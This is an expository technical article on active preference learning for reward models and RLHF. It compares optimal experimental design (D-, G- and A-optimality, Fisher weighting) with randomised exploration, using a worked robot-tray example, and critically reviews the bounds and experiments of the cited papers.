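# Randomised exploration and optimal experimental design in active preference learning

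## What does a machine choose when it asks people to compare?

In active preference learning, a machine-learning algorithm learns what people want by showing them pairs of options and asking which is better. "Active" means that the algorithm, or learner, decides which pairs to show. A pair might be two robot movements, two rankings of search results or two chatbot answers. The learner uses the replies to fit a reward function, which assigns a score to every possible behaviour, and then looks for behaviour with a high score. Developers of language models use much the same approach, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

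Comparisons are popular because people are bad at giving ratings. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, describe absolute scores as noisy, badly calibrated between people and expensive to collect at scale. Users find it easier to say which of two things they prefer, and their choices are more consistent. But each answer still takes someone's time. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that the training data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, contained only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. This is far less than the internet-scale text used to train GPT-3, which InstructGPT was built on.

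Because people can give only a few answers, it matters which pairs they see. Researchers have two main ways of choosing. One, optimal experimental design, is to pick the pairs whose answers should reduce uncertainty the most. The other, randomised exploration, is to draw a reward function at random from those that still look plausible and act as if it were true. The two methods can lead to quite different questions.

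### One round

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the learner selects two policies in each round. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The learner runs both policies in the environment to obtain two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It may then ask a person which trajectory is better. This request is called a query, and the reply is a single bit. Wu and Sun represent the decision to ask as a separate variable, equal to one or zero in each round, so a round without a query still requires two runs but takes nobody's time.

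For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa with a note that such things change, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

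There are far too many trajectories for the learner to estimate each one's reward separately. Learners usually describe each trajectory by d numbers, called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, with the weights forming an unknown vector θ*. In a language model, the features can be the values in the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 values in LLaMA 7B.

As a toy example, suppose a robot carries a tray across a room, and each crossing has two features, a score for speed and a score for clearance from the furniture. Crossing A has features (3, 1) and crossing B has (1, 2). People care equally about both features, so θ* = (1, 1), which the learner does not know. A is then worth 4 and B is worth 3. Subtracting B's features from A's gives the feature difference x = (2, −1), which determines everything the learner can find out by comparing A and B.

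### From answers to a reward function

People do not always choose the option with the higher reward. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers the first option is

σ(θ* · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reward difference between A and B is 1, so A wins with probability 0.73 and B wins about a quarter of the time. Several independent arguments support this formula. For example, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) defines a measure of simplicity for models of paired comparison and shows that Bradley–Terry maximises it under plausible constraints. The model is still a strong assumption, since it implies, for instance, that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must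 prefer A to C at least as reliably as they prefer A to B or B to C.

It also implies that only differences in reward are observable. Adding ten to the reward of every crossing would not change the probability of any answer. If the learner asks someone to compare a crossing with itself, x is zero and either answer is equally likely, so the learner gains no information.

To estimate θ*, the learner looks for the weights under which the observed answers were most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂. Writing y = 1 when the first option won and y = 0 otherwise, it minimises

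−Σ [y log σ(θ · x) + (1 − y) log σ(−θ · x)]

over all θ up to some maximum length. A statistician would recognise logistic regression with feature differences as the inputs. The problem is convex, so standard software solves it quickly.

If ten people compare A with B and seven choose A, the best fit satisfies 2θ₁ − θ₂ = log(7/3), or about 0.85, where the true value is 1. That is one equation for two unknowns. The weights (1, 1.15) satisfy it and are close to the truth, but so do (0, −0.85), which would mean that people are indifferent to speed and dislike clearance. A thousand more answers about A and B would still give only one equation, but a different pair can give a second. Crossing C is slow and brushes the furniture, with features (1, 0). Comparing it with A gives x = (2, 1), and so an estimate of 2θ₁ + θ₂. Together, the two comparisons determine both weights.

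### Measuring what the learner knows

The design matrix V does the bookkeeping:

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ,

where the sum runs over all queries so far, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that keeps V invertible. Take λ = 1. Before any query V is the identity, with determinant 1. After one comparison of A with B its rows are (5, −2) and (−2, 2), and its determinant is 6.

The learner can use V to compute its uncertainty about any pair, including pairs that nobody has compared. For a pair with feature difference x, this uncertainty is √(xᵀV⁻¹x). After the single query, it falls from 2.24 to 0.91 for A against B, but stays at 2.24 for a pair whose feature difference is (1, 2), which is at right angles to the difference between A and B.

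This measure turns into a guarantee through the confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) is at most β². It is narrow in directions that the learner has queried often and wide in directions it has neglected. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true θ* lies inside it in every round t at once, where β² is of the order

κ[log(1/δ) + d log(t/d)] + λ.

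The predicted reward difference for any pair is therefore wrong by at most β times the uncertainty measure above. It matters that this bound holds in every round at once, because the learner uses earlier answers to choose later queries. Even a simple win rate may be biased when queries are chosen this way, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) note in their survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*.

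However, V does not account for how predictable an answer is. A beats B 73% of the time and C 95% of the time, and a predictable answer carries little information. Fisher information corrects for this by multiplying each term x xᵀ by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first option wins. Adding the same λI gives the matrix H. The factor is 0.197 for A against B and 0.045 for A against C. Both feature differences have the same length, so either query would raise the determinant of V to 6, but the determinant of H would rise to 1.98 for the first query and only 1.23 for the second. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare an uninformative query to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. They also recall the textbook result that, with enough data, the errors of the maximum-likelihood estimate are approximately Gaussian and their covariance is the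 inverse of the Fisher information.

Because p depends on θ*, the learner has to compute H from its current estimate of θ*. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does this in the theoretical version of its algorithm but uses V in the practical version because V takes less computation to update.

The constant κ in the formula for β² connects the two matrices. It is the inverse of the smallest slope that the logistic function can have over the reward differences considered possible. (Deb and colleagues, among others, use κ for the slope itself.) If differences can be as large as m, then κ = 2 + e^m + e^(−m), which is about 5 for m = 1, 22 for m = 3 and 22,000 for m = 10. H is always at least V/κ, so a learner that relies on V can overestimate its information by at most a factor of κ. Most queries are far from this worst case, so guarantees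 that contain κ are often pessimistic. Building the ellipsoid from H instead removes κ from its radius, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues observe that a factor of √κ then returns in the regret bound, and they keep V.

### Three costs and three goals

A learner uses human answers, interaction with the environment and computation, and it can often use less of one by using more of another. It might generate hundreds of trajectory pairs and send only the best twenty to annotators, which is sensible in a simulator but much less so with a physical robot. Many algorithms in this field also need a lot of computation because they rely on an RL oracle, a subroutine that takes any reward function and returns a nearly optimal policy for it. In practice each call is a full run of reinforcement learning, so calling the oracle in every round can make the whole procedure very slow.

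What counts as success also varies. One goal is low regret, the total reward lost during learning. If V* denotes the value of the best policy (no relation to the design matrix), a round with policies π and π′ adds

½[(V* − V^π) + (V* − V^π′)]

to the regret. Suppose the robot's best possible crossing, call it Ideal, is fast and keeps well clear of the furniture, with features (3, 2) and reward 5. If every policy produces the same crossing each time, showing A and B costs 1.5, and showing A and C costs 2.5. Showing Ideal twice costs nothing.

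The second goal is a small suboptimality gap, V* − V^π̂, where π̂ is the single policy the learner delivers at the end. Losses along the way do not count, and learning under this rule is called pure exploration. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. When treatments for a severe disease are tested on patients, each wrong treatment does harm, whereas a cosmetics firm testing formulas for a cream cares only about the one it will sell. The two goals conflict. For ordinary bandits, where the learner sees numerical rewards, Bubeck and colleagues proved that the lower a method's guaranteed regret, the larger the gap it must sometimes leave at the end.

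A third goal is an accurate reward function, with θ̂ close to θ* in every direction, which is a stronger requirement than a good policy. Any positive weights on speed and clearance make Ideal the best of the four crossings, so a learner that estimated the weights as (0.1, 5) would still choose it. But a reward function can also be right almost everywhere and still fail where accuracy matters. Das and colleagues construct a case with N prompts and two answers to each. All the prompts but one have feature difference (1, 0), and the remaining one has (−½, √3/2). A learner that draws far fewer than N prompts at random will probably never see the exception. If rewards are large enough that the better answer nearly always wins, its estimate points along (1, 0), and it picks the worse answer on that prompt. Das and colleagues use this case to argue against choosing prompts at random, but their argument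 depends on measuring the gap at the worst prompt. Averaged over all N prompts, the loss would be very small.

### The case without states

Much of the theory comes from a simpler problem, dueling bandits. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the slot machine, the learner repeatedly picks one of several arms and observes its reward. In the dueling version, it picks two arms and observes only which one won. It can compare any pair because there are no states to travel through. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, was motivated by search engines. In its example, a company installs a search system with K built-in ranking methods for a new customer. The system mixes the results of two methods and records which method's links people click.

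They measure regret by the share of users who would have preferred the best method to the ones shown. Their algorithm explores until it has identified a winner with high confidence, then compares that winner with itself from then on, which adds no further regret if the choice was right. They also found that the most efficient known methods for finding a maximum from noisy comparisons do badly on regret, because they make too many comparisons involving options far from the top. Those methods count every comparison equally, whereas the regret from a comparison depends on how good the two options are.

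Deb and colleagues show that an existing algorithm, MaxInP, can be awkward for a system with real users. It displays the most uncertain pair among the options that might still be best, and both may be poor. Their variant adds a trusted baseline option. Showing the baseline twice would be safe but would provide no information, so the variant shows it next to whichever promising option is most informative.

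### Two ways to choose

The information-driven approach scores each candidate pair by how much its answer should narrow down θ*, and queries the pair with the highest score. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, a robot picks the two trajectories for which the person's answer has the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward weights (the mutual information). D-optimal design, the most common version in the theory, maximises the determinant of V or H. The score does not depend on how good the options are, except that H gives less weight to comparisons in which one option is much better than the other.

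In randomised exploration, of which Thompson sampling is the best-known form, the learner draws a reward parameter θ at random from around its current estimate, with more spread in the directions it knows less about. It finds the best policy for that θ and asks for a comparison between the resulting trajectory and one from another policy, such as the previous round's. The learner doesn't score pairs for information, but it still finds informative ones because different plausible reward functions lead to different behaviour.

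The four crossings show how much the two can differ. For a first query with λ = 1, the table gives the increase in each determinant and the regret. The figures for H use the true θ*, which a real learner would have to estimate.

| Pair | Feature difference | First option wins | Increase in det V | Increase in det H | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −1) | 73% | 5 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| A and C | (2, 1) | 95% | 5 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
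| B and C | (0, 2) | 88% | 4 | 0.42 | 3 |
| Ideal and A | (0, 1) | 73% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Ideal and B | (2, 0) | 88% | 4 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Ideal and C | (2, 2) | 98% | 8 | 0.14 | 2 |
| Ideal and Ideal | (0, 0) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A D-optimal learner that uses V would have people compare Ideal and C, the pair with the largest feature difference, although nearly everyone gives the same answer. One that uses H would have them compare A and B, neither of which is the crossing people want. A randomised learner may be certain that people like speed but uncertain whether they mildly like or mildly dislike clearance. Some of its draws then make Ideal the best crossing and the others make A the best, so it eventually compares the two. Their feature difference is (0, 1), which isolates the one weight still in doubt, at a regret of only 0.5. Once the learner is confident that both weights are positive,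 it produces Ideal almost every time and learns hardly anything more, even if its estimate of how people trade speed against clearance is still poor.

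## How does a D-optimal design choose comparisons?

The D-optimal learner that relied on V first compared Ideal with C, the pair that raised the determinant of V the most. The determinant matters because it sets the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.

The axes of the ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of V. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue v, the ellipsoid extends a distance β/√v from its centre. Its volume is proportional to the product of these distances, and the determinant of V is the product of the eigenvalues, so

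volume = c β^d / √(det V),

where c depends only on d. Quadrupling the determinant halves the volume. The radius β grows slowly with the number of queries, but the formula for it does not depend on which pairs the learner chose. For a given number of queries, the design with the largest determinant therefore has the smallest ellipsoid. Researchers usually maximise log det V, which peaks in the same place and is easier to optimise.

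An ellipsoid can have a small volume and still be long and thin. A diagonal V with entries 5 and 1 has determinant 5, and one with entries 2 and 2 has determinant 4. The first is better under D-optimality, although it leaves one weight much less certain than the other. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances, which is 1.2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second is better under that criterion. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses A-optimality to get a short confidence interval for each score separately, and offers D-optimality for cases where the scores matter jointly.

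### The value of one more query

Adding a query with feature difference x changes V to V + x xᵀ. To find the new determinant, write u = V^(−1/2)x and factor V out, which leaves I + u uᵀ. This matrix stretches space by 1 + uᵀu along u and leaves all other directions alone. Hence

det(V + x xᵀ) = det V · (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x),

and the query adds log(1 + xᵀV⁻¹x) to log det V. The term xᵀV⁻¹x is the square of the uncertainty measure from the previous section. So the query that adds most to the determinant is the one whose reward difference the learner can currently predict least well.

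A greedy learner repeatedly queries the pair with the largest xᵀV⁻¹x, updates V and recomputes the values. The values for the four crossings are shown below.

| Pair | At the start | After Ideal and C | After A and B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal and C | 8 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| A and B | 5 | 4.56 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 4 | 2.22 | 0.72 |
| Ideal and B | 4 | 2.22 | 0.48 |
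| Ideal and A | 1 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Comparing Ideal with C removes most of the uncertainty about how A compares with C, because the two pairs' feature differences point in similar directions. It barely reduces the uncertainty about A and B, so the learner queries that pair next. It then keeps alternating between Ideal–C and A–B. Five queries chosen this way raise the determinant to 251, whereas querying each of the six pairs once raises it only to 188. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' procedure therefore uses fewer queries by stopping as soon as the determinant reaches the value that one query on every pair would have given.

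Greedy selection avoids the hard combinatorial problem of finding the best possible batch of a given size, in which the value of each query depends on the others. Every added query makes V larger and V⁻¹ smaller, so the gain from any other query can only shrink. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, for functions that have this property and never decrease, a greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume λ > 1, which makes log det V positive before any query is added, so the same fraction applies to log det V itself.

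The guarantee applies to the logarithm of det V, so it is weaker when measured by the ellipsoid's volume. If the best batch would add 10 to log det V, shrinking the volume 148-fold, the theorem guarantees an addition of only 6.3, which shrinks it 24-fold.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

When the learner can make many queries, it can choose proportions instead of individual pairs. Let π(x) be the share of queries that go to the pair with feature difference x, and let V_π be the sum of π(x) x xᵀ over all candidates. A D-optimal design maximises log det V_π, which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of xᵀV_π⁻¹x over all candidates, which is the worst-case variance of a predicted reward difference, up to a constant. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, if the candidates span all d dimensions, a design is D-optimal exactly when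 it is G-optimal, and exactly when this largest value equals d.

The proof first shows that no design can have a worst-case variance below d. For any design, the average of the variance xᵀV_π⁻¹x, weighted by π, is the trace of V_π⁻¹V_π, which is d, and the maximum is at least the average. Next, if the learner shifts a little weight towards a candidate x, log det V_π changes at the rate xᵀV_π⁻¹x − d. At a D-optimal design no shift can increase log det V_π, so none of these rates is positive and no candidate has a variance above d.

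For the four crossings, the optimal design spends half of the queries on the pair Ideal and C and half on the pair A and B, a pattern the greedy learner also followed. The variance is exactly 2 for these two pairs and less than 2 for the other four. Spreading the queries evenly over all six pairs gives a worst-case variance of 2.85, so the learner would need about 40% more queries for the same precision.

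After n queries in the optimal proportions, the uncertainty about every candidate pair is at most √(d/n), where d is the number of features. This includes pairs that nobody has compared. For a given d, the bound is the same however many candidates there are. There is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs, so rounding the proportions up to whole numbers of queries adds at most d(d+1)/2 queries.

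The Frank–Wolfe algorithm is a standard way to find the proportions. It starts from any design, finds the candidate with the largest variance, moves some weight onto it and repeats. By the theorem, the largest variance approaches d only near the optimum, so the algorithm can stop once that variance is close to d. Each step requires a search through all candidates, which becomes slow when an annotator ranks several items at once, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five items from a hundred. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) therefore searches only a random sample of the subsets at each step. The search is much harder still if the candidates are policies rather than stored answers.

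### Predictable answers

So far, every query with the same x has counted equally, whatever people are likely to answer. Weighting by Fisher information can completely change how queries rank. The gain from a query is log(1 + xᵀV⁻¹x) without weighting and log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x) with it. For illustration, suppose V and H are the same matrix, with 5 and 1 on its diagonal, so that the learner has a fairly precise estimate of the weight on speed and a poor estimate of the weight on clearance. Suppose also that θ = (0, 4), meaning that people are indifferent to speed and care a great deal about clearance.

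| Feature difference | Unweighted gain | First option wins | p(1 − p) | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.18 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.049 |
| (0, 1) | 0.69 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| (1, 1) | 0.79 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The unweighted rule picks (1, 1) and ranks (1, 0) last, while the weighted rule ranks (1, 0) first by more than a factor of two. Nearly everyone prefers the crossing with more clearance, so asking about clearance again reveals little, even though it is the weight the learner knows less about.

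However, the weighted calculation uses θ, which is what the learner is trying to find out. If the true weights were (0, 0.5), the comparison (0, 1) would have a weighted gain of 0.21, making it the best query among those that differ in one feature. A learner that wrongly believed θ = (0, 4) would calculate a gain of only 0.018 and ask about speed instead, so it would skip the question that could correct its estimate. The unweighted rule cannot make this mistake, because V depends only on which pairs the learner has queried, not on the answers. The whole greedy sequence above could therefore be written out before the first answer arrived.

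### Designs fixed in advance

A company that trains a language model typically generates several answers to each prompt, picks two at random and sends the pair to annotators. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) propose choosing the pairs by D-optimal design instead. Their method, ODPO, computes the feature difference for every pair of answers to the same prompt and runs Frank–Wolfe to find a near-optimal share of the comparisons for each pair. It then sends all the selected comparisons to annotators in one batch and fits the reward weights once.

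Success is measured by the suboptimality gap at the worst prompt, and the learner uses pure exploration because rating two bad answers harms nobody. Comparing two excellent answers with almost the same features teaches the learner little, and it learns more by comparing either with a worse answer that has different features.

In Das and colleagues' example against random selection, a D-optimal design would use half of its queries on the one unusual prompt, so it could not miss that prompt. Those queries would be wasted if the prompt were garbled text that nobody will ever enter again.

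Scheid and colleagues prove that after T queries the expected gap is at most about

30 (d + 2)/√T · √log(4T/d),

plus a small remainder, provided T is at least d² and both θ* and the features of each answer have length at most 1. They also prove that no method can guarantee a gap below 0.0017 d/√T on every problem with at least 16 features. Nothing in that proof requires the pairs to be fixed beforehand, so adapting to the answers cannot improve the worst-case rate d/√T, though it may help on a particular problem.

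The result establishes how the error scales, but it is little help in estimating how many labels a real project needs. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of almost 18,000. With 36 features, it takes more than four million labels for the upper bound to drop below 2, the largest gap that the assumptions allow. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the condition that T be at least d² already requires 17 million labels, compared with the roughly 30,000 pieces of feedback used to train InstructGPT. Scheid and colleagues report no experiments that could show how the method performs with fewer labels.

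Having all the prompts at the start matters. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time, and the learner must choose a pair of answers to each before seeing the next. If all the prompts before the last involve only the first feature, and the last involves only the second, no strategy can learn the second weight in time. The gap at the last prompt then stays above a constant, however many prompts came before.

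*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem in which each query can be a question with K answers. The annotator either scores each answer or ranks them all. For rankings, the paper assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when K = 2. The goal is to order the answers to all L questions correctly, and the ranking loss is the number of pairs in the wrong order.

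The main theoretical step in "Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation" is to extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single feature vectors to lists. The annotator sees all the answers to a question together, so each question contributes all its feature differences at once. Under the optimal design, the worst-case variance, summed over a list, is still d. The paper's algorithm, Dope, computes the optimal proportions, draws questions at random in those proportions, fits θ and sorts the answers by estimated reward.

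When annotators give scores, the largest squared prediction error after n queries is of order d²/n, up to logarithmic factors. Uniform sampling cannot match this. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, only one of L questions involves a certain feature, so a uniform sampler asks it on average once every L queries, and their analysis gives an error of dL/n. The expected ranking loss falls exponentially in n. A pair with reward difference Δ contributes at most 2 exp(−Δ²n/8d), so the pairs with the closest rewards limit how fast the loss falls. When annotators give rankings instead, the bound on the squared error grows by a factor of K⁶, which Mukherjee and colleagues suspect is too pessimistic. They have no matching lower bounds, and they note that the design may not be the best for ranking because it targets prediction error.

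Dope did better in experiments than the constants in the theory suggest. The experiments, each averaged over 100 runs, compared it with uniform sampling, two simpler designs, and APO, the algorithm of Das and colleagues. On a synthetic problem with 400 questions, four answers each and 36 features, Dope needed 60 rankings to match what its closest competitors achieved with 100. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of answers by several language models, it needed 150 queries to match APO's result after 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference dataset, with two answers each, it needed 300 queries, while the best alternatives needed 1,000.

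The Nectar comparison favours Dope. Mukherjee and colleagues split each list into pairs before running APO, so each APO query apparently yielded one comparison, while each Dope query yielded a ranking of five answers, which gives the order of ten pairs. The Anthropic comparison does not have this problem. Both experiments used real questions but simulated annotators. The researchers fitted a reward model to each dataset, using 100 features for Nectar and 36 for Anthropic, and generated the annotators' feedback from that model, so the feedback exactly matched the design's assumptions.

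Both of these methods use unweighted designs, and the assumption that vectors have length at most 1 may make this look safer than it is. Under that assumption, reward differences cannot exceed 2, so even in the most lopsided comparison the lower-reward option is preferred 12% of the time. The weight p(1 − p) therefore stays between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring it misjudges the relative value of two queries by at most a factor of 2.4. The factor was 14 in the example with θ = (0, 4), where θ has length 4.

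Fixed designs still have the advantage that annotators can work in parallel, since no query has to wait for an earlier answer. They also take little time to compute. Mukherjee and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to find the design for 100 lists and 50 seconds for 800. Simpler probability bounds also apply when the pairs do not depend on the answers, and in a linear model with finitely many candidates the squared error improves from d²/n to d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

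### Designs that change with the answers

An adaptive design estimates θ from the feedback so far and uses the estimate to weight the next queries. The simplest version switches once, from an unweighted design to a weighted one. An appendix to *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* compares several learners on a synthetic problem with two answers per question and 500 queries per learner. Some switched after 100 to 400 queries, using the θ estimated from those queries. Another received the true θ* from the start, which is impossible in practice but shows how much perfect weighting would help.

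| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted throughout (Dope) | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Weighted after 400 queries | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Weighted after 300 queries | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Weighted after 200 queries | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Weighted after 100 queries | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| Weighted with the true θ* | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Knowing θ* would have cut the largest error by about 40%. Estimating it made the error worse in every case, and six times worse when the switch came after 100 queries. A likely reason is that 100 yes-or-no answers are very few for 36 weights. Logistic regression then tends to exaggerate the weights, which makes many answers look more predictable than they are. Later switches did not harm the ranking loss, which differed from Dope's by about as much as the statistical error. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that weighting is not worth the trouble, but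 they tested only learners that never revised their estimate after the switch.

A fully adaptive learner revises the design after every batch. It fits θ̂ to all the answers, computes p for every candidate pair, and recalculates H, including the weights of old queries. It then picks the pair with the largest p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x, adds that pair to H as if someone had already answered, and picks again until the batch is full. Updating H after each pick prevents the learner from filling the batch with near-copies of one question. Scheid and colleagues point out that the batch size links fixed and fully adaptive designs. The learner can react to every answer when each batch contains one query, but the design is fixed when all T queries are in a single batch.

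Shen and colleagues choose pairs for neural reward models in a similar way. In their view, good training data should cover the feature space widely and consist of comparisons with moderate reward differences. The weighted gain reflects both requirements, since xᵀH⁻¹x is large in directions with little data and p(1 − p) is large when neither option is a clear favourite. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty sampling, a common alternative, as choosing the pairs about which the reward model is least confident. This method uses only p(1 − p), so it favours near-ties.

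*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares these approaches on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, this time with the recorded human labels. Each learner received labels in batches of 50, and the researchers averaged the accuracy of the reward models over 50 runs. The paper's new method, which combines a term for uncertain answers with a term for poorly measured directions, led throughout. A fixed D-optimal design did well early on and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually did almost as well as the new method. The researchers attribute the slowdown of the D-optimal design to its failure to use the labels. This explanation fits the results, since early estimates of θ are too poor to be useful and later ones are not. But the dataset holds only one label for each pair, so repeating a comparison returns the same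 label. This would handicap any design that relies on repeating its best comparisons, as D-optimal designs often do.

Choosing pairs carefully also changes the effect of labelling errors, such as those made by another language model acting as the judge. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that judge errors that cancel out over a typical set of comparisons may not cancel over the pairs an active learner selects, because selection gives some feature directions more weight than others. The paper therefore argues for including the judge's errors in the design itself, as well as checking the judge on ordinary data beforehand.

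The formulas for V and H assume that the features stay fixed while the learner estimates their weights, but training a whole neural network changes the features too. A design computed before training is then only a local approximation, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are.

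## Why can the learner not always ask the most informative question?

The designs described so far start from a list of pairs, such as pairs of stored answers to the same prompt. A sequential task has no such list. People can compare two trajectories only after two policies have produced them, and the learner chooses only the policies.

### Trajectories the learner cannot order

Suppose the robot with the tray could also cross through a courtyard, which is slow but free of furniture, with features (0, 4). Comparing this crossing with A would be the best first query, because the feature difference of (3, −3) raises the determinant of V by 18, compared with 8 for Ideal and C. But the courtyard door is open on only one run in ten. When it is shut, the robot turns back and makes crossing C instead. A learner that tries the door and compares the result with A therefore gains 18 one time in ten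 and 5 otherwise. That averages 6.3, which is less than the 8 it would gain by comparing Ideal with C.

The learner could also keep trying the door and question people only about the runs on which it was open. Each query would then add 18 but take about ten attempts. (Later methods that select queries from trajectories already collected rely on this trade.)

This assumes that the learner knows about the door. Usually it must explore to find out where its actions lead before it can work out which comparisons are possible. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list this as one of the difficulties that distinguish reinforcement learning from dueling bandits.

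Language models are an easy case in that the learner can produce any text it likes, because adding a word has a predictable result. It still has to find the most informative one, and with 800 choices for each word there are more than 10¹⁷ possible six-word texts.

### The search over policies

When outcomes are random, the natural substitute for a trajectory's features is φ(π), the average features of the trajectories that policy π produces. The greedy rule from the previous section then becomes: find the two policies with the largest

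‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ in the V⁻¹ norm,

which is √(xᵀV⁻¹x) with x = φ(π) − φ(π′). Researchers call this quantity an exploration bonus. Even in a small maze that the learner knows perfectly, finding its maximum can be very hard.

The reason is geometric. Each policy has a visitation distribution, which gives how often the policy takes each action in each state. The sum of the state-action features, weighted by these frequencies, is φ(π). The possible distributions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random. For a known reward function, the value of a policy is linear in its visitation distribution, so a learner that moves from corner to corner, always improving, must end at the best one.

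The exploration bonus is a convex function, shaped like a bowl. Its maximum is also at a corner, but here a corner can be better than all its neighbours and still far from the best. Checking every corner is impractical, since a maze with 20 junctions and four moves at each has about a trillion deterministic policies. Maximising a convex function over a polytope is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues credit Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2021) with showing that this difficulty applies to exploration bonuses even with a finite number of states and known dynamics.

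The most informative question can be hard to compute, as the example of a robot in a corridor of rooms shows. The robot turns left or right in each room, and some pairs of rooms are linked. Each link has its own feature, which starts at 0. In one of the two linked rooms, a left turn adds 1 to the feature and a right turn subtracts 1, and in the other room the signs are reversed. The feature therefore ends at 0 if the robot turned the same way in both rooms, and at 2 or −2 if it did not. A robot that always turns left gets 0 for every feature. If V is the identity, the most informative trajectory to compare with this one turns different ways in the two rooms of as many linked pairs as possible. Finding it means dividing the rooms into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is the maximum-cut problem and is NP-hard.

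Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, but a robot that tosses a coin in every room gets at least half of it in expectation. On average, the robot turns differently at the two ends of half the links, so the expected squared length of its feature difference is at least half the maximum. The exploration bonus for this policy is still zero, because its average features are zero, the same as those of always turning left.

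The corridor is hard because it has as many features as links. When there are few features, the learner can search over directions in feature space. For each direction, it can find the two policies furthest apart along it by running ordinary reinforcement learning twice, once with that direction as the reward weights and once with the opposite direction. With two features, searching a hundred evenly spaced directions would come within 0.1% of the best pair. But the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of features, d. Randomised exploration avoids the search by drawing a direction at random.

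A learner can also use an approximate design. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) considers a grid operator who asks households which of two changes to their electricity use they would prefer. The operator can ask about any pair of changes, but there may be infinitely many pairs. For this case the paper cites a 2016 result by Hazan and Karnin that uses an argmax oracle, a subroutine that returns the best option for given weights. About d² log d calls to the oracle produce a design with only d different queries. Its worst-case uncertainty is within a factor of order √d of the optimum, and matching the optimum can take d times as many queries.

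An RL oracle serves the same purpose for policies, so the method should also work for sequential tasks in which the learner can compute φ(π). But it would be slow, since d² log d is almost 10,000 for d = 50 features.

### Choosing every pair before the first answer

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with unknown dynamics by exploring the environment before collecting any human feedback. Their algorithm, REGIME, uses this exploration to build a model of where actions lead, then uses the model to estimate φ(π). In each of N rounds, it picks the pair of policies with the largest exploration bonus and updates the design matrix as if someone had answered. It then runs each pair once and sends all N pairs of trajectories to annotators together. Finally, it fits the reward weights to their answers and returns the policy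 that scores best in the model.

The exploration step relies on a reward-free RL oracle, a subroutine that returns a model for predicting the next state. For every policy, these predictions must be accurate on average over the states that the policy visits. The model may therefore be inaccurate in states that no policy can reach with appreciable probability. This requirement is still stronger than that of an ordinary RL oracle, which needs to find a good policy for only one reward function at a time.

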